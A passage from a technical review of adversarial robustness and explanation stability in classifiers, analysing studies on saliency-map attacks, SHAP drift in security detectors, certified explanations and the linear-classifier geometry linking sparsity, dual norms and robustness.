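Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, tried to change one kind of robustness without the other. (This is not the group that trained networks with guide maps.) In their test, an attacker alters image $x_v$ so that its map $I$ resembles the map of a target image $x_t$. They measure explanation robustness by the distance that remains after the attack,

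$$\mathcal{L}_e = \lVert I(x_v + \delta) - I(x_t)\rVert^2,$$

averaged over 22,350 pairs of images. A larger distance means that the attacker came less close to the target.

They then added a term to adversarial training that depends on how much the map changes under random noise $\zeta$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}(x_{\text{adv}}, y) + \lambda\lVert I(x+\zeta) - I(x)\rVert^2.$$

Training favours maps that stay the same under noise when $\lambda = 50{,}000$ and maps that change when $\lambda = -3{,}000$. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with gradient times input. Distances are in units of $10^{-7}$, and the last column is the share of the initial distance that the attack removed.

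| Network | Training | Accuracy under attack | Distance before | Distance after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Ordinary | 0.0% | 10.4 | 6.2 | 40% |
| Small | Adversarial | 35.1% | 16.9 | 6.9 | 59% |
| Small | Adversarial, stable maps | 35.3% | 3.6 | 1.3 | 64% |
| Small | Adversarial, unstable maps | 34.9% | 19.0 | 7.6 | 60% |
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 0.0% | 14.0 | 6.1 | 56% |
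| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 29.1% | 32.0 | 21.9 | 32% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial, stable maps | 29.7% | 12.0 | 8.0 | 33% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial, unstable maps | 29.3% | 70.2 | 36.3 | 48% |

Across the small adversarially trained networks, the final distance varies sixfold while accuracy under attack stays within half a percentage point. Robustness of predictions and of explanations therefore do not have to change together, and this explanation score could not rank these networks by robust accuracy.

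The networks trained to have the most stable maps, by the more usual definition of stability, had the worst explanation robustness scores. This happened because the extra training term made the maps of different images more alike, so the attacker started close to the target. Chen and colleagues noticed that these maps also spread over more pixels, which can reduce the distance between them. For example, two perfectly even maps of four pixels, (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) each, are identical, whereas (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) are a squared distance of 2 apart. The score therefore partly measures how sparse the maps are.

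The share of the distance removed largely avoids this problem, but results on this measure are inconsistent. Adversarial training made the attack more effective on the small network and less effective on ResNet-18. Another experiment used TRADES at increasing strengths. Accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 34.9%, and the final distance almost doubled, from 6.2 to 11.6, which fits the expected link. But the starting distance also rose, and the attack removed nearly the same share of it from the ordinary network (40%) as from the most robust one (38%).

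The evidence has weaknesses. Chen and colleagues measured robust accuracy with a ten-step gradient attack, not AutoAttack. On Fashion-MNIST, the extra term did change robust accuracy, raising it from 74% to 87% for the small network with stable maps. All the small adversarially trained networks on this dataset also scored higher under attack than on unaltered images, which should be impossible, since an attacker can always leave an image as it is. The results for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet don't have this problem and support the main finding, although the explanation scores differ less.

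### Stability of SHAP values in security classifiers

In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarey compare the two kinds of stability in models that detect phishing sites and malicious network traffic. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, while XGBoost adds up many small trees that each correct the earlier ones. The robustness index is a model's average accuracy as the attack grows from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. The explainability stability index (ESI) uses $\bar{D}(\varepsilon)$, the average absolute change in the SHAP values at attack size $\varepsilon$:

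$$\mathrm{ESI} = 1 - \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \frac{\bar{D}(\varepsilon)}{\bar{D}(\varepsilon_{\max})}\,d\varepsilon.$$

They attacked these models in three ways and computed both scores for two of the attacks, ZOO and Square Attack. ZOO estimates the gradient by changing features slightly and recording the effect. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that raise the error. Each cell shows the result under ZOO, then under Square Attack.

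| Dataset | Forest, robustness | Forest, ESI | XGBoost, robustness | XGBoost, ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.915 / 0.793 | 0.287 / 0.230 | 0.980 / 0.362 | 0.111 / 0.117 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.806 / 0.184 | 0.142 / 0.184 | 0.886 / 0.299 | 0.068 / 0.155 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.679 / 0.482 | 0.214 / 0.105 | 0.973 / 0.460 | 0.159 / 0.105 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.654 / 0.492 | 0.140 / 0.093 | 0.997 / 0.438 | 0.056 / 0.176 |

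XGBoost looks very robust to the ZOO attack only because of gradient masking. Its output changes in steps, so ZOO can't estimate a useful gradient and alters the features more or less at random. This rarely changes the prediction but still shifts the SHAP values. Rajhans and Khawarey conclude that prediction robustness and explanation stability are separate properties and need to be measured separately.

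They don't report a correlation between ESI and robustness. Across the eight combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation calculated from their figures is −0.38 when both scores come from ZOO, −0.25 when both come from Square Attack, and +0.57 when ESI comes from ZOO and robustness from Square Attack. With only eight points, none of these is clearly different from zero.

The ESI is also a poor way to compare models, as Rajhans and Khawarey acknowledge. It divides by the largest drift, so it reflects only the shape of the drift curve. If drift grows in proportion to the attack, the index is 0.5 whether the SHAP values move a little or a lot. On HIKARI-2021 under Square Attack, XGBoost's SHAP values moved about ten times as far as the forest's, but XGBoost got the better index because its drift built up more gradually. The absolute drift figures aren't comparable either, because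 the SHAP values are in log-odds for XGBoost and in probabilities for the forest.

A comparison within one type of model would avoid both problems. Rajhans and Khawarey nearly made one when they retrained XGBoost on attacked phishing data, which raised its robustness index under Square Attack from 0.372 to 0.755. They did not report the stability of the retrained model's explanations, so it is unclear whether those improved too.

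*Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026), their earlier study of a small neural network, reports that features with steep gradients also tended to have unstable SHAP values, although the examples it names for the two groups are different features. Some link is automatic, as a linear model with independent features shows. There, a feature's gradient is its weight, and its SHAP value is that weight times the feature's distance from its average, so changing every feature by the same amount moves the SHAP values of the features with the largest weights the most.

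### When the score exaggerates the instability

The usual score for images is top-k intersection, the share of the k most important pixels that are still among the top k after the attack. It ignores how far the importance moved. If the three most important pixels are the 2nd, 4th and 6th in a row, and the attack shifts the importance to the 3rd, 5th and 7th, the score is 0, although a person would hardly see a difference.

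Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (AAAI 2024), therefore also count a pixel if it is within a small window around one of the other map's top pixels. Under the old score, even random noise looked like a strong attack. In the row of pixels, a window of one pixel in each direction raises the score from 0 to 1. On handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST, the same window raised average stability under attack from about 40% to over 90%. For one photograph of a flower, the score rose from 0.14 to 0.95 when they used a larger window and forced the top pixels to spread out.

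The new scores can overstate how similar two maps are. Suppose two unrelated maps of a 224 × 224 photograph, which has about 50,000 pixels, each have their top 1,000 pixels scattered at random. With a window extending three pixels in each direction, the new score would be about 0.62, compared with 0.02 for top-k intersection, so a score of 0.7 would be only slightly above chance. In a survey, 70% of answers fitted the new score better, but Kamath and colleagues counted an answer in its favour even if the person preferred the map of the altered image.

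They also compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on ImageNet after adding random noise. Each cell gives the top-k intersection, then the score with the three-pixel window.

| Explanation | Ordinary | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 / 0.79 | 0.17 / 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 / 0.71 | 0.19 / 0.73 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 / 0.76 | 0.56 / 0.97 |

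Here, adversarial training clearly improved the stability of only DeepLIFT's attributions, and it made the plain gradient less stable by both scores. The stability gains that Bhusal and colleagues found on three small datasets may therefore not extend to full ImageNet.

*Rethinking Robustness* (2025) points out that stability scores based on adversarial attacks depend on the model's robustness, so they don't measure the explanation method alone. The paper proposes comparing explanations for inputs that the model treats as similar.

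### Does stability cost faithfulness?

The easiest way to stabilise a map is to average it over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does. Dombrowski and colleagues instead round off the kinks in the network while computing the explanation, which takes one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad usually takes 10 to 50 of each. Both methods made manipulation much harder, and rounding off the kinks also recovered the original maps from manipulated images.

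Tan and Tian (2023) prove in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* that a model's robustness determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model already has stable explanations. For other models, smoothing makes explanations more stable but can make them less faithful. They prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad and support their theory with experiments on six explanation methods and four network architectures.

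The first result seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, probably because the two studies mean different things by robustness. Tan and Tian's theory is about how fast outputs can change near an input, whereas robust accuracy measures only whether the class changes. Networks with the same robust accuracy can therefore differ in how fast their scores and gradients change.

How serious the trade-off is depends on what the explanation should be faithful to. In the two-feature example, averaging the gradient over noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 changes it from (1, 1) to about (1, 0.14) at the input (1, 0). The smoothed gradient misstates the slope at that point, but the second feature can never move the score by more than 0.02, so a small attribution arguably describes its influence better. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) also finds that more smoothing lowers fidelity, but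 it measures fidelity against the plain gradient, so a smoothed map scores lower even where the plain gradient is misleading.

### Certified explanations

Researchers can also prove that a map is stable within a certain distance of the input, instead of testing it with attacks. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) did this for a version of SmoothGrad, guaranteeing a minimum overlap between the top pixels before and after an attack. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee for each pixel, and its approach works with any attribution method.

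For each of 100 noisy copies of the image, they label the top K% of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant". They certify a pixel if they can be confident that it gets the same label more than 75% of the time, and otherwise leave it undecided. As in Cohen and colleagues' guarantee for predictions, the safe distance is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(0.75)$, which is 0.10 for their noise level of 0.15. The guarantee applies to the combined map from the noisy copies, not to the map of the original image.

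This distance is very small. One of Ghorbani and colleagues' examples changes every colour value in a photograph by 8 steps out of 255, which is a straight-line distance of about 12 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The guarantee is valid, but it doesn't rule out the attacks that first made people worry about explanations.

Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet networks. For maps over input pixels, they could certify almost nothing for the plain gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. The best methods were RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the effect on the score, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the score backward through the network layer by layer.

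Maps from a network's last layers were more stable, but not always more useful. The researchers put four photographs of different classes in a grid and checked how many of the pixels certified as important fell in the photograph of the class being explained. In ResNet-18, last-layer gradient maps were among the most stable, yet their important pixels fell in the right photograph no more often than chance, because the maps showed nearly the same grid pattern for every image.

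## Theory from geometry: why the link depends on the attack

Adversarial training makes the saliency maps of image classifiers sparser, but the more robust malware detectors had more even explanations. Both findings fit the geometry of linear classifiers, because the weights that best protect a classifier depend on which changes the attacker can make. The same geometry shows when the alignment between an image and its saliency map equals robustness. Researchers have recently extended part of this analysis to small neural networks.

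### The distance to a flat boundary

A linear classifier computes a score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and answers according to its sign, so its decision boundary is the flat surface where the score is zero. A change $\delta$ to the input moves the score by $w \cdot \delta$. The most that a change of size one can move it is the dual norm of the weights, which Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, define as

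$$\lVert w \rVert_* = \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le 1} |w \cdot \delta|.$$

Because the score is linear, a change of size $r$ can move it by at most $r\lVert w\rVert_*$, and the best attack moves it by exactly that much. To reach the boundary, the attacker has to move the score by $|f(x)|$, so

$$\text{distance}(x) = \frac{|f(x)|}{\lVert w \rVert_*}.$$

If the limit is on the largest single change, the attacker alters every feature by the full amount, so the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. If the limit is on the sum of changes, the best attack alters only the feature with the largest absolute weight, and the dual norm is that absolute weight. If the limit is on the straight-line length of the change, the dual norm is the length of the weight vector. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) restates a 1997 result by Melachrinoudis that covers all three cases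 with one formula. The best attack changes feature $i$ in proportion to $|w_i|^{q-1}$, where $q$ is 1 for a limit on the largest change, 2 for straight-line length, and grows without bound for a limit on the sum. The higher $q$ is, the more the attack concentrates on the features with the largest weights.

Suppose two linear classifiers, A and B, each have four features and no constant term. A has equal weights, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and B has sparse weights, (1, 0, 0, 0). Both give the input (1, 1, 0, 0) a score of 1.

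| What the attacker's limit applies to | Dual norm, A / B | Distance for A | Distance for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single change | 2 / 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sum of changes | 0.5 / 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Straight-line length | 1 / 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sparse model is safer in the first row and the even model is safer in the second, although the input, scores and weights are the same in both. The difference grows with the number of features. If A spreads its weight evenly over $d$ features and still has length 1, its distance is $\sqrt{d}$ times smaller than B's in the first row and $\sqrt{d}$ times larger in the second. For a 224 × 224-pixel colour photograph, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388.

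When attacks are limited by straight-line length, the two models are equally robust, so sparsity alone doesn't help. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion for linear models. Optimising for robustness to attacks limited by their largest change leads to sparse weights, but when the limit is on straight-line length, a dense model can be nearly optimal, given some assumptions about the data.

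Neural networks have curved boundaries, but the formula can still be roughly right near an input. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, show that if the boundary is nearly flat around its closest point, the gradient at that point replaces the weights in the formula. They cite evidence that state-of-the-art image classifiers have such boundaries, at least along random directions.

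They also compare attacks with random noise. When the limit is on the largest change, a linear classifier tolerates random noise roughly $\lVert w\rVert_1/\lVert w\rVert_2$ times as large as the attacks it tolerates. This factor, the sum of the absolute weights divided by the length of the weight vector, is 2 for A and 1 for B. Multiplying it by the distances in the first row gives 1 for both, so a test with random noise would rate A and B about equally robust even though B withstands attacks twice as large.

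### Why two proxies can point in opposite directions

Before Melis and colleagues applied peak evenness to attributions, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, had used it for the weights of linear classifiers. There it has an exact meaning. Multiplied by the number of features $d$, it is

$$d\,\mathcal{E}_2(w) = \frac{\lVert w\rVert_1}{\lVert w\rVert_\infty} = \frac{\text{distance under a limit on the sum of changes}}{\text{distance under a limit on the largest change}}.$$

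For A, the ratio is 2/0.5 = 4, and for B it is 1. Evenness therefore compares a classifier's robustness to two attackers and doesn't measure its robustness to either. If A's weights doubled while its score stayed at 1, both distances would halve but its evenness wouldn't change. The brittle-score resembles the dual norm for an attacker with a limit on the largest change, but leaves out the score in the numerator.

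Real training chooses weights and scores together, but Faghri and colleagues use an older result to justify holding the score at 1. Among all linear classifiers that give every training input a score of at least 1 on the correct side, the most robust is the one with the smallest dual norm. Which linear classifier is most robust therefore depends on how the attack is measured.

They also found that the training algorithm can determine which kind of robustness a classifier has, even without training on attacked inputs. When a linear model has more features than training examples, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Ordinary gradient descent tends towards the weights that are most robust when the straight-line length of the attack's change to the input is limited. Coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time, tends towards those that are most robust when the largest change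 to any feature is limited. Sign gradient descent, which adjusts all weights by the same amount, tends towards those that are most robust when the sum of the sizes of the changes is limited. A difference in evenness between two models may therefore only reflect the use of different optimisers.

Sparsity also depends on how the input is described. In linear convolutional networks, gradient descent tends to find weights that are sparse in frequencies rather than pixels, and Faghri and colleagues show that these networks resist attacks that can change each frequency only by a limited amount. A single frequency covers the entire image, so such a network could have a very even saliency map and still be sparse in frequencies, which is the sparsity that matters for this attack.

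Demontis and colleagues tested the prediction with support vector machines that differed only in the penalty on their weights. They used a spam filter with 200 terms and a detector of malicious PDF files with 114 keyword counts, and let the attacker alter a limited number of words or keywords. The most robust version penalized the largest weight, which is the dual norm for this attack and leads to weights of similar size. In an illustration where the attacker tried to turn a handwritten nine into an eight, the same version did better when the attack was limited by the sum of the changes, while the standard support vector machine did better when it was limited by the straight-line length of the change.

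### How malware detection differs from the simple case

The geometry supports the basic idea of Melis and colleagues' study, because an attacker who can add only a few features resembles one whose total change is limited. Sec-SVM's cap on weights directly limits the relevant dual norm. But their setting differs from the simple case in several ways.

Each feature is either present or absent, so the attacker can add the feature with the most useful weight only once and then has to move on to the next. The formula therefore gives only a lower bound on the distance. If the score is 1 and the absent features have weights of −0.5, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.2, the formula gives a distance of 2, but evasion takes all four additions.

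The attacker also can't remove features, which can reverse the result. Suppose the malware has the first two of four features, so its input is again (1, 1, 0, 0). A detector with weights (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) gives it a score of 1, and two additions bring the score down to the boundary. Detector B, with weights (1, 0, 0, 0), also gives it a score of 1, but no addition can lower it. B is therefore safe from this attacker even though its evenness is the lowest possible. This can happen because evenness doesn't depend on the signs of the weights, but an attacker who can only add features needs negative weights to lower the score.

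Demontis and colleagues saw this happen with PDF files, where the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. One of their support vector machines had lower evenness than the standard version but was more robust. They concluded that the measure should match the changes the attacker can make. For the malware detectors, a natural measure would be the evenness of the negative weights of features that an app lacks.

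Melis and colleagues instead measured the evenness of attributions. The geometry supports this measure better for comparing detectors than for comparing apps within one linear detector, where every app has the same dual norm. Melis and colleagues restrict their metrics to attacks that alter few features in 0/1 data, and suggest developing a different measure for continuous data.

### When alignment equals robustness

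Evenness describes the shape of a map without reference to the input. Alignment compares the two, and Etmann and colleagues derived it from the same distance formula for straight-line length. For a linear classifier without a constant term, the score is the inner product of the input and the weights, and the weights are the gradient. The distance to the boundary is then

$$\rho(x) = \frac{|\langle x, w\rangle|}{\lVert w\rVert_2} = \lVert x\rVert_2\,|\cos\delta|,$$

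where $\delta$ is the angle between the input and the map. This is exactly the definition of alignment.

Distance and alignment can differ when the score includes a constant term. With weights (3, 4) and no constant term, the input (2, 1) has a score of 10, and both distance and alignment are 2. If the constant is −9, the score drops to 1 and the distance to 0.2, but the alignment is still 2. An input can therefore match its map very well and still be close to the boundary.

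Many neural networks consist of linear steps and ReLU functions, which replace negative values with zero. If such a network has no constant terms, doubling the brightness of an image doubles every score. For any function with this property, the score equals the inner product of the input and the gradient, so the network behaves like a linear classifier in this respect even though its gradient varies between inputs. Real networks do have constants $b_k$, and Etmann and colleagues show that the score for class $i$ splits into two parts:

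$$\Psi^i(x) = \langle x, \nabla_x \Psi^i(x)\rangle + \sum_k b_k\,\frac{\partial \Psi^i(x)}{\partial b_k}.$$

The first part depends on how well the image matches the map. The second, $\beta^i(x)$, comes from the constants and stays the same within each region where the network is linear.

With more than two classes, there is another complication. The distance depends on the difference between the scores of the predicted class and its closest competitor, but the saliency map shows only the gradient of the predicted class. Let $g$ be that gradient, $g^\dagger$ the gradient of the score difference, and $\beta^\dagger$ the difference between the constant parts. A bar means that a vector is scaled to length one. If $\tilde\rho(x)$ is the distance that the network would have if it were linear around $x$, and $\alpha(x)$ the alignment, then

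$$\tilde\rho(x) \;\le\; \alpha(x) + \lVert x\rVert\,\lVert \bar g^\dagger - \bar g\rVert + \frac{|\beta^\dagger|}{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}.$$

The second term on the right is the error from using the wrong gradient, and the third is the error from the constants. Etmann and colleagues state only this upper bound, which alone does not show that a well-aligned input is safe. But the same steps give a lower bound, so distance and alignment differ by at most the sum of the two error terms.

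These error terms can be very large for photographs. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels with values around 0.5 has a length of about 194. If the two scaled gradients differ by only 0.1, an angle of about six degrees, the first error term is about 19. In the CLEVER study, attacks on ordinary ImageNet networks needed perturbations of length below 0.7. A handwritten digit has a length of about 9, so the same angle gives an error of at most 0.9. This helps explain why alignment and estimated distance were closely correlated for individual digits but showed no visible correlation for individual ImageNet photographs.

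The linear approximation was not the problem, since on both datasets $\tilde\rho(x)$ correlated strongly with the distance that a good attack found. Computing $\tilde\rho(x)$ from the score differences and their gradients is therefore a better way to find vulnerable photographs than checking how well the map matches the image. But it requires one gradient per class, or 1,000 for ImageNet.

Across whole ImageNet models, median alignment nevertheless rose with median distance. Etmann and colleagues also studied a simpler version of the bound, which uses $g^\dagger$ throughout, so its only error comes from the constants. They measured the share of its right-hand side that came from alignment. For ImageNet, this share grew from below 0.55 to almost 0.85 as the models became more robust. The more robust models were therefore also closer to the idealised linear case, which is a second reason for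 alignment to rise. On digits, the constants began to dominate the score difference once the median distance reached about 2.4, and alignment stopped rising at about the same point.

All of this assumes that the size of a change is measured by straight-line length. For the input (1, 1, 0, 0), classifiers A and B both have an alignment of 1, but their distances differ under the other two limits. Under one, the distance is 0.5 for A and 1 for B, and under the other it is 2 for A and 1 for B. An alignment score for those attacks would have to divide by the matching dual norm. Etmann and colleagues left open whether using another norm would change their results.

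### Why adversarial training shrinks weak features

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, followed what adversarial training does to individual weights. They considered one-layer models with labels $y$ of +1 or −1 and an error of the form $g(-y\langle w,x\rangle)$, where $g$ is convex and never decreases. Logistic regression is an example. If the attacker can change each feature by up to $\varepsilon$, the worst change moves every feature by $\varepsilon$ against the correct answer, and the error becomes

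$$g\big(\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1 - y\langle w,x\rangle\big).$$

The sum of the absolute weights, the dual norm for this attack, now appears inside the error. Each training step then changes weight $w_i$ in proportion to

$$y\,x_i - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i).$$

The first term pulls each weight in the direction in which its feature predicts the label. The second pulls every weight towards zero with the same force. Suppose two features have positive weights, and the average of $y\,x_i$, which measures a feature's strength, is 0.6 for one and 0.1 for the other. Ordinary training pulls both weights up. Under adversarial training with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the average pull is about 0.4 on the stronger feature's weight and −0.1 on the weaker one's, so the weaker feature's weight shrinks. This is the same mechanism as in the example by Tsipras and colleagues, where adversarial training dropped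 many weak features in favour of a strong one.

The exact theorem describes only the average effect of a single training step, not the final weights, and it applies only to groups of features that are independent of all the others once the label is known. Neighbouring pixels are not independent, so they have to go into the same group. The theorem then covers only a weighted average over the group and can't show whether the weight concentrates on a few pixels inside it.

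In these models, sparse weights lead directly to sparse explanations. For a baseline $u$, integrated gradients gives feature $i$ the share

$$\frac{(x_i-u_i)\,w_i}{\langle x-u, w\rangle}$$

of the change in output, so a feature with zero weight gets no attribution. One could also get sparse weights without attacks, by adding the sum of absolute weights to the ordinary training error. Chalasani and colleagues compared the two approaches. The table shows how much each raised the Gini index of integrated gradients over ordinary training, with the loss of accuracy in percentage points in brackets.

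| Dataset | Model | Adversarial training | Penalty on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom (tabular) | Logistic regression | 0.06 (2.5) | 0.06 (2.6) |
| Spambase (tabular) | Logistic regression | 0.17 (0.9) | 0.15 (0.1) |
| Handwritten digits | Convolutional network | 0.06 (0.8) | 0.004 (0.4) |
| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional network | 0.06 (4.7) | 0.008 (3.4) |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional network | 0.081 (0.57) | 0.022 (1.51) |

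For logistic regression, adversarial training and penalizing the weights are nearly equivalent, as the theory implies, because the gradient is proportional to the weights. In the convolutional networks, which the theorem doesn't cover, adversarial training worked much better. A deep network's gradient depends on products of weights from many layers, so a penalty on each weight doesn't make the gradient sparse. The two approaches didn't lose exactly the same amount of accuracy in this comparison, but Chalasani and colleagues also varied the strength of both, and adversarial training gave the better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity throughout.

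They also proved a result about stability. For the same one-layer models, adversarial training is identical to ordinary training with an added penalty on unstable explanations. The penalty is the largest total attribution that integrated gradients can give when it explains the change in error between the input $x$ and a nearby input $x'$:

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) + \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\lVert \mathrm{IG}^{\mathcal{L}}(x,x')\big\rVert_1 = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,y).$$

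This is because every feature's change raises the error under the worst attack, so all the attributions have the same sign and add up to the total increase.

This equality concerns an explanation of how the *error* changes between two neighbouring inputs, which makes it less surprising than it sounds. The usual question is whether an explanation of the *output*, relative to a fixed baseline such as a black image, stays the same. Chalasani and colleagues argue that the two are close for one-layer models, but they don't prove it. In deeper networks, one kind of robustness can change without the other. Chen, Huang and colleagues changed the stability of explanations while robust accuracy stayed nearly constant.

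### From linear classifiers to two-layer networks

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues) extends the argument to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The gradient of these networks differs between inputs, so penalizing one set of weights is no longer enough.

They start by rewriting adversarial training. Suppose a network gives a score $f(x)$ between 0 and 1, the label $y$ is 0 or 1, and the error is $|f(x)-y|$. For an input with label 0, the error under attack is the highest score within reach of the attacker, which is

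$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} f(x+\delta) = f(x) + \Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} f(x+\delta) - f(x)\Big].$$

The first part is the ordinary error, and the second is the largest rise in the score that the attacker can cause. For label 1, the second part is the largest fall instead. Adversarial training is therefore ordinary training plus a penalty on how far the score can move in the harmful direction. For a small $\varepsilon$, the score is almost linear within the attacker's reach, so it can move by about $\varepsilon\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_*$. The average penalty over the data is then about $\varepsilon$ times the mean dual norm of the gradient.

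They also add weight decay, a common penalty on the squared weights, with strength $\lambda$. They then let the number of training examples $n$ and the number of neurons grow without limit while the attack limit $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ shrink to zero. The attack limit must shrink slowly enough that random variation in the data doesn't hide its effect, and the ratio $\lambda/\varepsilon$ must approach a fixed positive number $\alpha$. One valid choice is to use as many neurons as examples and set both $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ to $n^{-1/3}$, which is 0.1 for a thousand examples and 0.01 for a million.

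Under these conditions, the best networks approach a classifier with the lowest possible expected error (at least along some subsequence of growing $n$). If several classifiers share that lowest error, the limit is one that also minimises

$$\int \lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_*\,d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal{B}}.$$

The first term is the dual norm of the gradient, averaged over the data distribution $\mu$. The second is the Barron semi-norm, which is the smallest weight-decay penalty among all such networks, of any width, that represent $f$.

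The two penalties can still influence the result after $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ have vanished because they only affect the choice between equally good classifiers. Dividing the whole training objective by $\varepsilon$ shows why. Any error above the minimum then grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so accuracy takes priority, while the penalties stay finite and still distinguish between classifiers with the minimum error.

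If the attacker's limit is on the largest change to any one input feature, the dual norm is the sum of absolute gradient values. This norm is 2 for a gradient like classifier A's and 1 for one like B's, so the penalty is smaller for B's sparse gradient. If the limit is on the straight-line length of the change, the dual norm is 1 for both, and the theorem gives no reason to expect sparsity.

The preference for sparsity has exceptions. If two features always have the same value, weights of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) give the same scores, and their absolute values add up to 1 in both cases. For a linear classifier, the Barron semi-norm is the length of the weight vector, which is 1 for the first and about 0.71 for the second, so it breaks the tie in favour of the even weights. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph often have nearly the same value, so this may matter in practice.

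The penalty can also be low because the gradient is zero for many inputs. Lunk and colleagues expect gradients to be zero for many inputs and sparse for the rest, which are mainly those close to the decision boundary. Where the gradient is zero, the saliency map is blank, as it is for the toy spam filter above its cap.

### Testing the prediction about the attack

Lunk and colleagues first built a two-dimensional dataset with a central square in which both labels are equally likely. Every classifier is equally accurate there, so accuracy doesn't determine where the boundary runs. Ordinary training gave a ragged boundary that followed random quirks of the data. Training against attacks limited by the largest change to either feature gave smooth boundaries with stretches parallel to the axes, where only one feature matters. Training against attacks limited by the straight-line length of the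 change also gave a smooth boundary, but it ran roughly diagonally.

For image classifiers, they used two measures of sparsity. One counts gradient values below a threshold, but it also rises when the whole gradient shrinks, which robust training tends to cause. The other, Hoyer sparsity, does not depend on overall size:

$$\frac{\sqrt{d} - \lVert g\rVert_1/\lVert g\rVert_2}{\sqrt{d}-1}.$$

It is 0 for classifier A and 1 for B. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, both measures rose as the attack limit used in training increased. Even a small limit, which hardly affected accuracy, considerably lowered the sum of absolute gradient values. A histogram for ImageNet shows that very few values are exactly zero, so "sparse" here means most values are very close to zero.

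In the most informative experiment, they changed the attack, training the CIFAR-10 network against attacks measured by straight-line length. Its robustness and the sum of absolute gradient values both changed, but Hoyer sparsity did not rise, and it fell slightly at larger limits. Weight decay alone had little effect on sparsity. This is good evidence that the type of attack causes the sparsity. It also counts against the simpler idea that any robust training makes maps sparser by removing noise, although the comparison covers only one architecture on one dataset.

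A more demanding test would train a model against attacks that are limited by the sum of their changes. The dual norm is then the largest gradient value, so gradients should become more even than under ordinary training, as the weights of Sec-SVM do. Lunk and colleagues did not report this test.

They also trained two-layer networks, the type the theorem covers, to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10. The Hoyer sparsity of the networks' gradients was about 0.12 after ordinary training with or without weight decay, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with the penalty from the theorem. Sparsity increased, as predicted, but the gradients were still not very sparse, since a map of Gaussian noise with as many values would score about 0.21. Hoyer sparsity also doesn't measure whether a map shows recognisable structure, because shuffling all its pixels would leave the score unchanged.

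### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers two classes and one hidden layer. Lunk and colleagues expect it to extend to more classes and to deep residual networks, but the mathematics needed for other deep networks doesn't exist yet. The theorem also describes the best possible network for the training objective, which training may not find. With cross-entropy, the usual error measure for classifiers, the objective is similar but not identical to that of standard adversarial training, though the two gave similar results in the experiments.

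A more serious gap is that $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero in the theorem, whereas in practice it stays at a fixed value such as 8/255 and the network gives up some accuracy to become robust. In the limit, accuracy always comes first, and the gradient penalty matters only if several classifiers tie for the lowest expected error. With cross-entropy, only one function can have the lowest expected error, because cross-entropy is strictly convex and the theorem assumes that data can occur everywhere in the input space. The limit would then be the same with or without attacks. The central square in the artificial dataset creates a tie in accuracy and in absolute error, but not in cross-entropy, which is lowest there when both labels get a probability of one half. Lunk and colleagues used cross-entropy for that experiment, so its boundaries show the effect of the penalty at a particular attack size,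 not in the limit. The rewritten training objective explains sparsity in real networks better than the theorem about its limit, because in the objective the penalty competes with accuracy at any attack size.

The theorem also doesn't address faithfulness. Sparse and dense gradients describe the local slope of the score equally well, and neither shows how the score would change if a whole object disappeared from the image. The theorem doesn't cover integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, which Lunk and colleagues leave for future work.

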